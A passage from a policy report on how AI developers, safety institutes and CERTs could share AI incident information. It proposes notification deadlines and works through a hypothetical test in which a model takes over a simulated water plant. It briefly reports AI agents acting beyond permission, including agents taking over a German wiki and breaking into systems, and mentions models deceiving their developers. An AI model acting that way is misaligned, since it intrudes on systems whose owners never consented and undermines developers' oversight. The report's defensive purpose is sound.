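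New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's normal one, but it applies only to events the law covers. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. New York modelled its final law closely on California's, so an agent that read files on a statistics server would probably not count under either. California's reporting duty also doesn't apply to a capable model trained efficiently enough to fall below the law's threshold.

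The European rules have similar gaps. In September OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the incident did not fit neatly into either of the code's categories with deadlines, security breaches and serious harm. Fortune found that the European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the report arrived in time to be useful.

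For a CERT, the last row of the table matters most. A developer could comply with all three laws and still leave the owner of a hacked system to find out from the news. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a section on reporting incidents externally, and the company has published a separate framework for reporting misbehaving models. These commitments are useful, but a company can change its own policy, so a CERT should get a written promise of direct notice.

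### An agreement that a CERT could sign

A CERT could sign much the same short agreement with each large developer and with an AI safety institute. The deadlines here are proposals.

| Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own agent may have entered a system without permission | The developer tells the owner and the CERT | 24 hours after first suspicion |
| A customer is using a model to attack an essential service | The developer phones the CERT | 2 hours |
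| A model completes an industrial test that no earlier model could | The tester tells the CERT | 1 working day |
| The CERT suspects that an attacker used a model | The CERT asks the developer to preserve records | The same day |
| The CERT closes an incident in which AI was used | The CERT briefs the institute | 30 days |

The CERT and the developer each name two contacts and a phone number that someone answers at night. The CERT also gives the developer a list of the bodies it will warn, including the AI safety institute and the sector regulator, so that a warning doesn't sit with one agency for days.

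The first message should fit on a page and cover what happened or what the model did, when, which systems or equipment it involved, how sure the sender is, and what the recipient should do now. If an agent has broken into a system, the developer should also describe the flaw it used, so that the system's owner can fix it before the investigation ends.

The developer must keep the full logs and let an agreed outsider examine them. After an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, US congressman Greg Casar objected that OpenAI had given hand-picked investigators only six days of supervised access. Those investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. An advance agreement can settle who examines the logs and for how long.

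The parties can use the Traffic Light Protocol, which CERTs already know, to mark how widely each message may be shared. RED restricts a message to the people who receive it, AMBER lets recipients share it with people in their organisation and its clients who need to see it, GREEN allows sharing with a wider community, and CLEAR allows publication. Each RED message should come with a short AMBER or GREEN version that the CERT can send to operators, because otherwise the CERT may know about a danger and be unable to warn anyone.

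Developers will also want to know whether a regulator could use what they disclose against them. Australian law limits how the national cyber coordinator can use information that a company volunteers after an incident, as the Department of Home Affairs explains to the health sector. In a country without such a law, the CERT can promise not to pass on a report for enforcement, but that promise may not bind a court or another agency.

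The parties should test the agreement twice a year, at least once at night. In the simplest exercise, the developer phones in an invented break-in and the CERT times how long it takes to reach the system's owner. A harder exercise would use an incident that nobody's procedures cover.

Institutes should also use incidents to improve their tests. An institute could add gateways like the one in Monterrey to its ranges, some with factory passwords and some with multi-factor authentication, and measure how well each setup resists attacks by newer models. The CERT can supply the technical details without naming the victim. In return, the institute should tell the CERT which protections no longer work.

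### A model that solves an industrial range two weeks before release

In a hypothetical case, an institute tests a model two weeks before its developer plans to release it. The model takes over a simulated water plant in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed to do.

| Day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 14 days before | The institute phones the CERT and the developer, marking the result RED | The institute's head of testing |
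| Tuesday | Testers repeat the runs and check that the model did not exploit a fault in the simulation | The institute |
| Wednesday | A CERT engineer finds that the model got in through a type of remote-access gateway common in local plants; a scan finds 400 exposed ones | The CERT |
| Thursday | All three agree on a GREEN notice that describes the gateway but not the model; the CERT starts phoning owners | The head of the CERT |
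| Wednesday, 5 days before | The three discuss the release | The developer |
| Monday, release | The CERT publishes an advisory | The head of the CERT |
| 30 days after | The CERT scans again and sends the results to the institute | The CERT |

Four people who each reach 15 owners a day can phone all 400 in the seven working days before the model is released. If 60 percent of the owners act by then, 160 gateways will still be exposed.

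At the meeting on the second Wednesday, the CERT therefore has reason to ask the developer to delay the release, to open the model first to companies that make and maintain the gateways, or to block requests about industrial controllers from customers the developer hasn't verified. The CERT can't order any of these steps, and in most countries nobody else can either. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's incident deadlines would not require the developer to warn the CERT, because a test result isn't an incident.

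The developer could reply that it will lose customers if it delays the release and that a rival will soon release something similar, which would be a reason to prefer blocking over a long delay. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, the CERT would have about that long to reach the remaining owners before attackers could download a comparable model.

The result might be wrong. If the testers find on Tuesday that the model used a fault in the simulation, the CERT has lost a day of one engineer's time. Even if they find the fault a week later, the calls will have been worthwhile, because a person with a stolen password could have used the same gateways. The CERT can take steps like this early because they help whether or not the test was right. It should wait for better evidence before asking a plant to stop running.

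### Should sharing be voluntary or mandatory?

Supporters of voluntary sharing argue that developers, like operators, will share more with a body that can't punish them. A strict duty to report could also discourage developers from searching their own logs, because they would have to report only what they found. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through its own review.

Stone argues that disclosure should be a legal duty, because AI companies hold almost all the evidence and an affected organisation can't estimate its costs without it. PM&C similarly calls for cooperation backed by requirements to share information promptly. The Medicare case supports both arguments, because the company could have phoned the government at any time but waited 30 days and then emailed a public inbox.

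Australia is trying to combine the two approaches. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports recommendations to explore protections for developers who report incidents and near misses, and to consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The two could work against each other, because a lawyer who fears that a client will be prosecuted may advise it to say as little as possible. The law would need to state that prosecutors can't use a promptly filed report against the company that filed it, but can use evidence from elsewhere.

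Mandatory reporting makes most sense for incidents with an outside victim, because the owner of a hacked system needs to know and never agreed to take the risk. Test results and near misses are harder to define in law, and a developer could easily satisfy a badly written rule with useless reports. A voluntary agreement is a better start for these, at least until institutes know more about which results matter.

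### One body or two?

If the same agency tested models and responded to attacks, it wouldn't need a handover between two teams. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute, which shows how much delay a handover can cause. A small country may also be unable to afford two teams.

Keeping an AI safety institute separate from the agency that responds to cyberattacks also has advantages. Developers may hesitate to show an unreleased model to an agency with ties to intelligence services, which might want to use the model's abilities in their own operations. A separate institute can also publish results that an intelligence agency would keep secret, and its researchers don't have to abandon long tests whenever a utility is hacked.

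A large country can keep both an AI safety institute and a computer emergency response team (CERT), and put a member of each on a shared duty desk with the authority to see the other's urgent reports. A small country would do better to put one or two AI specialists inside its CERT and rely on foreign institutes for large tests.

### Secrecy or public warning?

Early notice of a model's abilities can reveal unpatched flaws and a company's release plans. If a CERT leaks either, developers will stop sharing. But warning only trusted partners leaves out the small utilities that most need help. Officials can also keep secrets for their own convenience. The emails tabled in the Australian parliament show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

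A CERT can usually warn the public without breaking confidentiality, because operators need to know what to disconnect, not which model prompted the advice. But a warning with no stated reason is less persuasive, so the agreement should set a date for publishing the reason, such as the day of the model's release or 30 days after the first notice, whichever comes first. Details that would help an attacker can stay secret until operators have had time to protect their equipment.

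### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

In August the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the United States designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. The sector would include chips, data centres and the models themselves. The group argues in its report that so many services depend on a handful of models that one attack could affect several sectors at once (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Physical attacks are a danger too, since Iranian drones have already hit Amazon's data centres.

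Designation would give AI companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Johnson he expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, perhaps under an existing sector such as IT. He also predicted a turf war over who would lead.

The case for protecting these companies is strong, but designating them as critical infrastructure may be a poor way to do it. Drinking water already has the status, and small American waterworks still don't have to assess their cyber risks. Designation alone would not have made OpenAI tell Australia about the breach. It would also let some of the world's richest companies ask for help from CISA, which has lost almost a third of its staff.

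Singapore's rules on critical systems owned by third parties offer a narrower alternative to designating the whole AI industry, from chip factories to chatbots, as critical infrastructure. If a power company couldn't balance its grid without a particular AI service, regulators could apply strict rules to just that service.

A CERT can start without a new law by asking each operator which vital functions would stop if its AI supplier went offline for a day. If many operators name the same supplier, the CERT should ask that supplier for a backup plan and include it in the next exercise.
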